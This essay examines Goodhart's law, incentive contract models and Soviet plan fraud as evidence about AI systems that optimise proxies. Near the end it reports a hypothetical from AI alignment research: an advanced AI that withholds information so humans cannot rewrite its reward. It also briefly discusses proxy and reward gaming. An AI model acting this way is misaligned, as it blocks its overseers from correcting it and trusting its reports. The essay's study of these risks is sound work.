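# Failures of targets and metrics in human institutions, and what they show about the harm from AI systems that optimise proxies

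## Proxies, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 in a remark about monetary policy. People now apply it more generally, to school tests, hospital waiting times, sales quotas and, more recently, AI systems, which developers train by rewarding a score. Campbell's law, from the same decade, is a related claim about social statistics. Both describe problems that arise when an institution wants one thing, can only measure another, and ties rewards to the measurement.

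Suppose a town wants its children to be good at arithmetic. Nobody can observe that ability directly, and the best evidence that a child acquired it, such as doing a job well or properly understanding a loan, comes decades later. So the town gives a forty-question test every June and looks at the scores. The score is a proxy, a measure that someone uses in place of a goal that is harder to observe. It may be a very good one, since children who know more arithmetic get more questions right.

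The town could do better by having an expert sit with each child for a day, but it doesn't have enough experts or time. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* finds the same constraints in scientific publishing. Journal editors would like to know whether a result will replicate before they accept the paper, but that information does not exist yet, and they can consult only a limited number of reviewers. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, adds some reasons for the gap between proxy and goal that are harder to excuse. People often choose a measure because the data are already available. Sometimes they have never agreed on the goal. A school may exist to produce curious children, employable adults or informed citizens, and no single number will track all of these.

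How much the gap matters depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how cleverly someone or something works to raise the proxy. A June test that nobody prepares for is under almost no pressure. The pressure rises if the town ties teachers' pay to the scores, and rises again if the teachers then hire a firm that specialises in studying past papers. The EA Forum's *Goodhart's Law*, a short entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by their number of papers, which leads some to split one paper into three.

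### Three claims that share a name

Goodhart's own version came out of a forecasting failure. As an adviser at the Bank of England, he had to find out whether the demand for money (how much money people would hold) could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. In 1970 the answer was a fairly confident yes, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader measure, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone should then be enough to control the money supply.

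Goodhart (1997) recalls in his memoir, *Whither Now?*, that lending and broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, and that the £M3 equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. He attributes much of this to the banks, which were now free to compete for deposits and offered such improved rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The M1 equation held up. Other countries had similar trouble, and the definition of money that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

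Goodhart wrote in a footnote for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The line was a joke, and an encyclopaedia-style entry written in Goodhart's voice, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes it as a throwaway resting on "limited empirical observation". The entry contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's worked-out argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy mislead about the new one. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, gives Goodhart some support. It reports a comparison of several developed economies in which the targeted measure of money related to the economy differently from the untargeted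 ones, which is a much weaker finding than a collapse.

This claim does not require anyone to cheat or come to harm. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government made £M3, a broad measure of the money supply, the centrepiece of its economic strategy, despite warnings from the Bank of England that the relationship was too unreliable for that role. When the Bank lifted a control on deposits that summer, £M3 rose by nearly 5% in a month, more than double its staff's forecast, but incomes did not surge to match. Although £M3 had failed badly as a proxy, inflation still fell at about the rate the government had wanted, alongside a short, sharp recession. Judged by narrower measures of money, policy had if anything been too tight.

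Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a harsher claim. He presented it at a conference in Hungary in 1974 and published it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He stated it as two laws. The more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it exists to monitor.

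Campbell's example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, shows both kinds of corruption. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could corrupt the indicator by leaving a complaint unrecorded until they had solved it. Prosecutors' bargains with suspects also corrupted justice itself, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the district's unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that some burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

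The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities. She was adapting a line that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Her example is the upper-second-class degree: the more everyone expects to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular graduate. Strathern's wording is broader than Goodhart's, since it covers every measure and omits his "tend to". It is narrower than Campbell's, because a measure can stop being good without the thing measured getting any worse.

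These differences matter for judging how much damage targets do. Goodhart's claim is about inference, as Manheim points out. Campbell's is about conduct, so an equation that stopped forecasting would confirm Goodhart's claim without bearing on Campbell's. Strathern's sentence can be true even of a target that did a lot of good. The town's test scores, for example, may come to exaggerate what its children know even as the children learn more. All three claims describe a direction in which things go wrong, but none gives a size, so they are compatible with both negligible and catastrophic harm.

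### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the failures by how they come about. Their simplest mechanism, which they call regressional, needs no change in anyone's behaviour. Suppose that the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. Whoever selects for a high M then selects for high G and for lucky noise together. If both are normally distributed and independent, the expected goal value of a candidate who scores m above the average is

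m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)).

If true quality and luck contribute equally to the variance in scores, a school that scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points better than average. A town that gives a prize to its top-scoring school is therefore partly rewarding a lucky year. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly benign, because under these assumptions the top scorer is still the best choice, though its expected quality is lower than its score suggests.

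Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the proxy to values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. The relationship may have been an approximation that was good enough in the usual range, or different causes may dominate beyond some threshold. For example, a hospital might find that, among stays of five to ten days, shorter stays are associated with better care, and then start discharging patients after one day, which is outside the range where it found that pattern.

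In the causal kind, someone raises the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal. Manheim gives the example of a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, awards marks for asking, and gets so many questions that they hold up the lesson. This can happen even when the person understands the causal relationship. A planner may know how wind speed determines a windmill's output and still build so many windmills in one valley that they slow the wind used in the calculation.

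Adversarial failure involves another party with aims of its own. Campbell describes a teaching experiment in Texarkana in which contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains on a test taught the children the answers to items on that test. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the other party already wants something and exploits the measure to get it from cases where the reward itself creates the motive. They call the second kind by its popular name, the "cobra effect", after the tale that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. They describe the episode as "supposed", and it should not count as evidence.

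*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first set out the four types, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections seem fair. Almost every scandal over an institutional target counts as adversarial, so the label is little help in judging how serious a given case is. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, look instead for a single process behind all such failures. Still, the four-way split shows something the scandals tend to hide, which is that regressional and extremal failures require only selection and so can occur where everyone is honest, or where the selection is done by something without motives. Manheim and Garrabrant also hold that the importance of all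 these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they think the subject is especially pressing for AI.

### Grades of severity, and the comparison behind them

We can know the mechanism without knowing how bad the result is. The town in the earlier example might, for instance, begin to pay its teachers according to the June scores.

The mildest outcome is inflation, in which the proxy rises by more than the goal does. If scores rise by ten points and real ability by the equivalent of three, the town overestimates how much its schools have improved, but its children are still better at arithmetic than they would otherwise have been. Displacement is worse. Effort moves to what the town measures, and unmeasured parts of the goal suffer, as when teachers cut science and music to make time for extra arithmetic. Whether the town has lost on balance depends on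 how much it values science and music, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The worst outcome is reversal, in which the goal ends up worse served than it would have been without the target. This would happen if months of drilling on question formats left the children knowing less arithmetic than ordinary teaching would have given them. In the simple model above, regressional failure alone produces nothing worse than inflation, and reversal requires one of the other mechanisms.

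All three grades depend on a comparison with the same institution without the target. Comparing with the year before is not enough, because ability might fall after the pay scheme starts only because a neighbouring town has hired away the best teachers, or might rise even though the scheme is holding it back. An ideal school is also the wrong benchmark, since every real school falls short of it with or without targets. Public outrage is a particularly poor guide, because a cheating ring that alters answer sheets makes headlines though it may amount to pure inflation, while the slow loss of science lessons goes unreported. Nobody ever observes the institution without its target, so researchers have to approximate it with similar places that had no target, with earlier trends, or best of all with a lottery that decides who gets the incentive. Much of any dispute about severity is about how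 close the approximation is.

Telling inflation from real improvement also takes an audit measure, a second measure of the same goal that nobody is rewarded for. The town could give a different test, unannounced and without consequences, to a sample of its children. Campbell saw the value of unrewarded measures in Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, although the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while census figures had until recently played no part in political decisions. The police in his other example faced no such check, because there was no independent record of the complaints they failed to write down. An audit measure becomes another proxy once someone's pay or reputation depends on it.

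The last quantity to track is the correction lag, the time from the start of a failure to its end. It includes the time before the failure is exposed and the time after, and the second can easily be longer. The £M3 equation had visibly failed by the end of 1973, within a couple of years of the reform that relied on it. Yet a British government built its strategy around £M3 in 1980 and retreated to a mixture of measures only after the overshoot, at least seven years after the fault was found. Those who set a target can have their own reasons for delay. According to the entry reposted as *Goodhart's law*, authorities like to be able to claim success, and may hold back when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the result.

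The harm that targets have done in human institutions may set an upper limit on the harm to expect from AI systems that optimise proxies, or it may understate that harm. Some writers take the record as reassurance and others as a warning. The reassuring inference depends on the recorded harm being close to the whole harm, and on whatever limited it among people, such as limited effort or an audit measure that someone was willing to act on, also working on AI systems. The warning requires evidence that harm grows with optimisation pressure, and some reason to think that AI systems will apply more of that pressure than people have or will evade the corrections that stopped people.

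## Economic models of paying people by an imperfect measure

Economists treat the town's trouble with its June test as a principal-agent problem. The principal, here the town, wants the goal and sets the task for an agent, here a teacher, who does the work and is rewarded according to the proxy. Models of this relationship quantify what Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern left open: how much a principal loses by rewarding the wrong thing, and how the loss changes as the reward gets stronger.

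The early models had only one kind of effort, and the difficulty in them was risk. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out the standard version. A worker's output equals effort plus luck, the employer sees only the output, and pay consists of a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit. A higher b draws out more effort, but it also makes the worker's income depend more on luck, and a cautious worker wants extra pay for that. The best compromise is

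b = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of luck, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more unpleasant. Without luck, the worker should keep the full value of every extra unit.

This did not explain why many people work for a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist and a bonus would change their behaviour a great deal. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argued that most jobs have several parts, so a bonus on one part also affects how the agent divides attention among them. Teachers who earn more for higher test scores may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that when pay depends on something other than the principal's own objective, the result generally falls short of the ideal even if the agent does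 not mind risk.

### Two actions and one bonus

A small model covers most of what matters here. Gibbons and Kaplan, in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit it to work that Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie published in 1994. The teacher chooses how much to do of two actions, a1 and a2, at a personal cost of (a1² + a2²)/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. The actions are worth f1a1 + f2a2 to the town, which cannot observe this value well enough to write it into a contract. The town can observe a test score, g1a1 + g2a2, and pays a salary plus b times the score. Neither side minds risk, so any problem comes from the measure.

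The teacher does more of each action until the bonus for one more unit only just covers its cost. That happens at a1 = b × g1 and a2 = b × g2. The surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort (pay drops out, since it only moves money from the town to the teacher), and it comes to

b(f1g1 + f2g2) − b²(g1² + g2²)/2.

This is largest when b = (f1g1 + f2g2)/(g1² + g2²). If we draw the value weights (f1, f2) and the score weights (g1, g2) as two arrows with an angle θ between them, the best bonus yields a share cos²θ of the surplus the town could have had if it saw everything. The share is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

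Suppose that a1 is teaching arithmetic and a2 is teaching children to reason, that a unit of either is worth 1, and that the test measures only arithmetic. The best bonus rate is then 1. The teacher does one unit of arithmetic and no reasoning, which gives a value of 1, a cost of 0.5 and a surplus of 0.5. Ideally the teacher would do one unit of each, for a surplus of 1, so the town gets half of what it could have had. It is still better off than with no bonus, because the children learn more arithmetic and the teacher would not have taught reasoning anyway. Gibbons and Kaplan also consider a principal who pays for a better measure. In this example, a test that covered both skills equally would be worth up to 0.5 to the town.

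The angle between the arrows is different from the correlation between value and the measure, though the two are easy to confuse. Gibbons gives an extreme case where value is a1 plus noise and the measure is a2 plus noise. If the noise in both comes from the same source, such as the state of the economy, value and the measure could move together almost perfectly for years. A bonus on the measure would still produce nothing of value, because it would reward only a2. A company's share price and accounting earnings are related somewhat like this, since booms lift both but earnings reflect only short-run actions. A strong past correlation is therefore poor evidence that a measure will make a good target.

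### When the actions compete for attention

In the model above, teaching more arithmetic does not make it harder to teach reasoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assume that the agent has limited attention and that the tasks compete for it. They also assume that people will do some work without a bonus, so the teacher does some unmeasured teaching anyway. The bonus can then reduce that unmeasured teaching.

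Their formula for the best bonus on the measured task is

b = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)).

B1 and B2 are the values of an extra unit of measured and unmeasured work, and the C terms describe how quickly the cost of effort rises. The denominator accounts for risk, as before. The new term is the ratio C12/C22, which is the amount of unmeasured work the teacher gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose luck does not affect test scores and both kinds of work are worth 1. If each extra unit of arithmetic displaces half a unit of reasoning, the best bonus rate falls from 1 to 0.5. If it displaces a whole unit, the best rate is zero. If reasoning is then worth more than arithmetic, the formula gives a negative rate, but a teacher can lower scores at will, so the best the town can do is offer no bonus. If doing more of one kind of work makes the other easier, the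 best bonus rate rises.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest example is a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. Suppose the builder is happy to work eight hours a day and does not mind how the hours are divided. If the owner pays a fixed wage and asks for four hours on care and four on speed, the builder will do that. Any bonus for speed, however small, gives the builder a reason to spend all eight hours on speed, which makes the job worthless and leaves the owner worse off than with no bonus. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk and the owner can measure the finishing date perfectly.

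Baker's model reaches the same conclusion in a different way. The agent may have only one kind of work to do, but knows when that work is useful, and the principal does not. A mechanic, for example, earns a commission on repairs. On half of all days the car in the garage needs work, and a unit of effort is worth 1. On the other days it needs nothing, and effort is worth 0. The commission is the same on both kinds of day. With the same cost of effort as before, the best commission rate is the average of (value × measure) divided by the average of (measure²), which is 0.5, and the surplus is half the ideal. If unnecessary repairs do as much damage as necessary ones do good, the best rate is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the two models are mathematically equivalent, since we can treat repairing on a day when it's needed and repairing on a day when it isn't as two separate actions.

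Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, quote the economist Canice Prendergast's rule of thumb never to offer performance pay where the same person diagnoses the problem and cures it, as the mechanic does.

### Principals who know what the agent can do, and principals who don't

So far, the worst a sensible principal suffers is a missed opportunity. Incentives can do active harm if the test rewards something damaging. Suppose a2 is now drilling children in tricks for guessing answers from the format of a question. A unit of drilling raises the score as much as a unit of teaching, but leaves the children confused and undoes two units of learning. The value is a1 − 2a2 and the score is a1 + a2. The teacher sets both actions equal to b, so the value to the town is b − 2b = −b. The harm therefore grows with the strength of the incentive, and the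 model sets no limit on it.

| Bonus rate b | Surplus when reasoning is useful but untested | Value when drilling is harmful but rewarded | Surplus when drilling is harmful but rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 |

A town that knows about drilling will never end up in the lower rows. It works out that any positive bonus would do net damage, so it offers none and loses only the 0.5 that honest teaching would have added. The same holds in any model of this kind, because a principal who understands the agent's options can always choose b = 0. The best contract therefore never serves the goal worse than having no target would. Modelled losses stay modest because the models assume a well-informed principal.

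Ordinary manipulation works the same way. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark in a footnote that if an agent can waste resources on manipulating the measure, the principal will weaken the bonus until the waste balances the gain in real work. *Inside Organizations* (Gibbons 2009) models an agent who can work or inflate the measure directly. If both raise the measure equally, the best bonus rate is 0.5, half of what it would be without manipulation. Even at this rate, which the principal chose with manipulation in mind, the agent spends as much effort on manipulation as on work, so the measure rises by twice as much as the goal.

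Suppose the town has never heard of drilling and believes that the score reflects teaching alone. It sets b = 1 and expects a score of 1 and a surplus of 0.5. Instead, the score is 2, the children lose a unit of learning, and the surplus is −2. After subtracting the cost of effort, the teacher is 0.5 better off than the town intended. Economists call such a gain an agency rent, meaning what an agent gets beyond the pay it would otherwise accept, because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does. Anyone who looks only at the scores will think the scheme is twice as successful as forecast. If the town concludes that bonuses work and doubles the rate, it moves to the bottom row of the table.

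In Gibbons's manipulation example, a principal who did not know about the manipulation would also set b = 1, and would lose the whole surplus but do no worse than with no bonus. Ignorance leads to reversal only when the overlooked action does enough damage of its own. How often real principals overlook such actions is disputed, and the answer matters a good deal for AI.

### Salaries, appraisals and other weak incentives

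If principals understand what their agents can do, we would expect weak incentives wherever much of the job is hard to measure and competes for attention with the part that is easy to measure. Workplaces mostly fit this prediction. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2025) describes performance pay as relatively uncommon in real organisations. Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that piece rates were fairly rare in manufacturing, and that firms that used them often monitored quality closely as well.

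Their stronger evidence comes from comparing similar jobs. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their stores and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, so they kept at least 90% of each extra dollar, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit, though the food and the work were much the same. It is much safer to give a strong incentive on current sales to a franchisee, who would bear the loss from running down the store, than to a manager, who would not. In the electronics industry, Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. This difficulty predicted the choice better than any other factor they studied.

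These patterns fit the multitask theory, but other explanations fit them too. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves offer two alternatives for the electronics result, one about who owns the customers' goodwill and one about stopping salespeople from selling rival products. The older theory also predicts weak incentives, because incentive pay exposes workers to risk. It is usually tested by checking whether incentive pay is lower in more uncertain surroundings. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds the evidence for that unconvincing, which somewhat strengthens the case for the multitask theory. Madsen and colleagues offer another explanation, in which promotions and perquisites provide much of the motivation that bonuses otherwise would.

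Under the third explanation, even a salaried official can be under heavy pressure to raise a number that no contract mentions, if they hope for promotion.

Employers can also motivate people without relying on a single formula. They can forbid activities that compete with the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom regard much red tape as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure. Employers can also give the measurable tasks to one worker, with a strong bonus, and the rest to another whose pay varies less with results, though Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that tasks such as speed and quality often cannot be separated. Most commonly, employers ask a supervisor's opinion. At Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer famous for its piece rates, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on the supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

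A court cannot enforce a bonus that depends on an opinion, so the worker has to trust the employer to pay it. In the model that Gibbons uses, the promise is believable only if the bonus is no larger than the present value to the employer of continuing the relationship. If the relationship brings the employer 3 a year and the employer discounts the future at 10%, a bonus of up to 30 is believable. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, show that the best contract can rely more on opinion when the formal measure is more accurate. The better measure makes the relationship more valuable, so the employer has more to lose by breaking a promise.

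Opinion has another advantage, which applies to the town that had never heard of drilling. Whoever writes a formula has to anticipate every trick, whereas a supervisor can notice one afterwards and withhold the reward. *Performance Measure Properties* (2007), an empirical study of how firms design bonuses, found that firms use rewards decided after the fact to deter manipulation. So a principal has some protection even from a harmful action they didn't foresee, provided that someone sees the action or its effects before the principal pays.

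Competition can undo some of this restraint. In *Bonus Culture*, by Bénabou and Tirole, firms compete for talented workers by offering steeper performance pay, which shifts effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. Each firm may know this and still offer the bonuses, because otherwise its best workers would leave. The resulting losses can be larger than those from a single dominant employer that keeps incentives too weak.

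If institutions tend to avoid strong incentives where they expect trouble, the targets we can study come disproportionately from places where someone thought a strong incentive was safe, did not consider whether it was, or felt unable to do without one. The historical record then contains little evidence about what strong incentives would have done in the many jobs where people saw the danger and paid a salary instead.

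### What the models leave out

Perhaps the largest omission is learning. In the basic model the agent chooses once, knowing every available action and exactly how each affects the score. Real teachers find out over several years which kinds of test drilling raise scores, and copy one another. The people who set pay schemes learn too, by noticing that something is wrong and changing the scheme. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their agents face the same tasks for all time, and leave the problem to later work. Without learning, the models don't represent how long a bad bonus lasts before someone stops it, so they can give the loss per year but not the total.

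The weights in the worked example are also constants. The hundredth unit of arithmetic the teacher does is worth as much to the town as the first, so the extremal failures that Manheim and Garrabrant describe cannot arise, and statistical theorems about extreme optimisation need different assumptions. Pay is a linear function of the measure too, while many institutional targets are thresholds. As Gibbons notes in the 2001 survey, a lump sum for reaching a quota gives a salesperson no reason to sell more once the quota is met, and studies of quotas and of bonus plans with ceilings and floors have found this kind of behaviour.

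The examples have one agent acting alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention collusion as something that bureaucratic rules try to prevent, but their model of two workers does not let them collude. Two teachers who mark each other's tests could both earn full bonuses without teaching anything, and a town that compared their results would be wrongly reassured to find that they agreed.

Finally, the simple models assume that measurement and enforcement work: both sides see the score, and a court makes the town pay. Other models partly relax this assumption. Gibbons's 2009 survey describes one, based on work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which a manager who wants more capital spends effort on making a project look good. Head office knows this and discounts what it sees by the right amount, so nobody is fooled. The manager still has to make the effort, because head office would discount an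 honest report too. The waste increases with the accuracy of the signal, since head office then gives it more weight. Acemoglu and colleagues go further by modelling army officers who may weaken the courts that are supposed to check them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this reasoning to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They compare the reward a developer specifies for an AI system to an incomplete contract, and draw the multitask lesson that focusing only on a measurable task may worsen performance on an unmeasurable one. One reason they give for wrong rewards is that designers did not, and perhaps could not, think of everything, like the town that had never heard of drilling. They also consider a more advanced system that expects a human to rewrite its reward and withholds information to keep the current one, which interferes with the principal's ability to learn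 that anything is wrong.

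## Soviet production targets in the archives

From the end of the 1920s until 1991, the Soviet Union ran most of its economy by production targets. Managers had strong reasons to hit them, and the planners who set them could see little of what went on inside a factory or farm. The economists' models predict trouble under these conditions. Older accounts relied on emigrants' memories and a censored press, but historians can now read the secret files of the courts, the Communist Party's investigators and the ministries.

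### Plans, bonuses and the ratchet

The Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, set the overall priorities. Planners turned them into quotas for each ministry and region, which divided the quotas among factories, farms and offices. As Harrison explains in *Forging Success* (2010), a study of Soviet accounting fraud, quotas for industry, construction and transport were usually in rubles at fixed prices, and those for food and timber were in weight or volume. A manager's income and reputation depended on the ratio of reported output to the quota.

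For a Soviet factory director, the last percentage point of the production target mattered most. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who published a book on Soviet factory managers in 1957, found that a director whose monthly output fell 1% short lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in a few cases up to 200%. The rest of the management team lost bonuses too. Repeated failure could bring reprimands, a transfer and lasting damage to a career. In the simple model of the teacher, each extra point on the test earned the same small sum. A Soviet director at 99% could gain a large part of a month's pay by reporting one more point, whether or not the goods existed.

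Going far above the plan was unwise because of the ratchet effect, by which planners raise next year's target to this year's result. For example, a factory with a plan of 100 units might be able to make 110 in a good year and 102 in a bad one. If it makes 110, it earns a larger bonus now, but its new plan is 110 and it will lose its bonus in the next bad year. It does better to make 101 every year and hide its spare capacity. In the 16 cases of false reporting for which Harrison has the claimed figure, the lowest claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%, even though the state paid generously for anything above 100%. Managers who were inventing output could have invented more, so their restraint suggests that they feared the ratchet, though a bigger lie would also have been easier to catch.

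Managers also hid capacity as insurance against late supplies or a sudden increase in the quota. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with equipment it was not supposed to have, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan overstated its yields by planting land it had not declared. The country may have lost a lot of output because factories chose to produce less than they could, but nobody can say how much, and investigators had no false report of it to find.

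The choice of unit also caused problems, though the usual example, a story about a nail factory, is partly satire. In the story, the factory made huge numbers of tiny nails when its plan counted nails, and a few enormous ones when the plan switched to weight. The giant nail comes from a cartoon in the Soviet humour magazine *Krokodil*, apparently from 1954, in which a manager shows off a single nail that meets the whole plan. *Newsweek* reported a tamer version as fact in 1957 and placed the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga, but nobody seems to have traced it to a Soviet record.

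The problem behind the joke was real. Alec Nove, a British economist who specialised in the Soviet economy, wrote in 1977 that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and thick for this sort of reason. This is a case of displacement, since customers did get steel but had to pay for and carry more of it than they needed. *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (Berzin, 2008), a memoir by a Soviet whale biologist, describes people turning new equipment into scrap because the plan called for a certain quantity of scrap.

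### Pripiski

Managers who could not meet the plan could falsely report that they had. Russians called the fictional goods in such a report *pripiski*, or "add-ons". The practice was a crime, because state plans had the force of law. It was also hard to do alone. A factory that reported a delivery it had not made left its customer short of goods needed for the customer's own plan, so the factory needed the customer to keep quiet.

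Harrison uses two sets of records. The first comes from trials that followed a secret government decree of July 1946 against false reporting. There were 160 trials by June 1947, and justice ministries sent Moscow short summaries of 59 of them. The second set comes from the Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members. Its files for 1943 to 1962 hold 101 cases of alleged plan fraud, of which investigators considered 88 proven.

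These frauds were large. Where the files give a figure, the average fraud covered 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the Party cases, and lasted seven or eight months. The average loss was about 125,000 rubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the Party cases, at a time when a public employee earned roughly 600 to 1,000 rubles a month. A few huge cases raise those averages, and the median loss was 20,000 rubles in the trials and 329,000 in the Party cases. These figures cover only frauds that someone detected and thought worth writing up, so we can learn little from them about the typical false report.

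In the mildest schemes, factories reported output before they had produced it. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported that it had completed its August plan, but it did not finish that plan until 15 September. By the end of September it was 44% short. The provincial Party secretary knew this and told the director to catch up quietly by 5 October. The factory reported success on 2 October, and four days later the minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. Workers who knew they had not earned the prize began to grumble, which is probably how the scheme was discovered. The army did get its tanks, about two weeks late.

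Other schemes left people worse off. In November 1960 officials in Ovruch, a district in Ukraine, issued receipts to collective farms for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms were to "store" until spring. The state paid 340 rubles a ton. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms bought them back on paper at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. The farms had met their delivery plan and the purchasing office had met its sales plan, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine did not get the potatoes. In another district, farms sent agents to buy butter from shops in Moscow and Leningrad and sold it to the state as their own, at a loss.

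Quality also suffered. In the last days of 1960, leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roofs. Repairs to the housing added the year before had already cost 11 million rubles.

Supervisors might have stopped much of this false reporting, but they were under pressure to report the same numbers. Local Party and government officials were promoted when the farms and factories below them fulfilled their plans, so they often helped hide shortfalls. People who reported fraud usually complained about their own bosses and suffered for it.

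The courts punished offenders harshly during the 1946–47 campaign, convicting 242 of the first 249 people they tried. Most went to prison and four were sentenced to death. The campaign was still tiny by Soviet standards, since the courts jailed more than 300,000 people in 1948 under a new law on theft of state property. Outside such campaigns, the Party mostly let people off. Four out of five of its cases ended in a transfer or something milder, and investigators considered prosecution in only about one in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the fraud. The Party had reasons to be lenient, because experienced managers were scarce, their superiors were often involved, and the plan itself might have been impossible, which leaders did not like to admit.

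Estimates of undetected fraud are guesswork. Emigrants told interviewers that small deceptions were everywhere, but that large ones were rare and dangerous. Harrison argues that there must have been at least a hundred minor offences for every reported one. His calculation uses a ratio from surveys in which scientists admitted to misconduct, and Soviet managers may have behaved differently. Still, it seems safe to say that the 88 cases proven in twenty years, in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises, were a small fraction of the total.

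Economists who used Soviet statistics could still estimate growth by assuming that managers overstated output by the same proportion every year. Nove proposed this in 1956, and it became known as the law of equal cheating. If output rises from 100 to 110 and managers overstate it by 5% in both years, the reported figures are 105 and 115.5, and the growth rate is still 10%. Harrison's records show that large-scale cheating in fact varied widely from year to year. Party cases peaked during the war, again in 1952 and most sharply in 1960, and the frauds were bigger in the years when there were more of them. He still thinks fraud is unlikely to have biased long-run growth rates much, partly because many schemes only moved output from one month to another, but it could have distorted the figures for particular years.

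### The Riazan meat affair

The 1960 peak came out of a campaign by Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. This meant raising national deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Gorlizki (2013), in *Scandal in Riazan*, reconstructs what happened in the farming province that Khrushchev chose to lead the campaign.

Riazan, a province south-east of Moscow, reported 48,400 tons of meat in 1958, and its plan for 1959 was 51,000. On 30 December 1958 the provincial Party pledged 75,000. Three days later an official arrived from Moscow and asked for 150,000, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf. Aleksei Larionov, the province's Party leader, agreed, and within a week *Pravda* had printed the pledge on its front page. On 16 December 1959 Riazan announced that it had delivered all 150,000 tons.

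It had really produced about 60,000. Investigators later worked out where most of the rest came from:

| Source of the reported meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat that Riazan produced and delivered | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere, including in Moscow's shops | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted but left on the farms to fatten, some counted twice and some imaginary | 31,200 |
| Receipts for meat that did not exist | at least 16,800 |

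The purchases were legal, though they went against the spirit of the campaign, and Moscow had authorised the fattening scheme that officials later abused. The fake receipts were fraud, and producing them required help from farms, shops, purchasing offices and accountants. Gorlizki finds that the five districts with the most fake receipts all had leaders whom Larionov had known and promoted for years.

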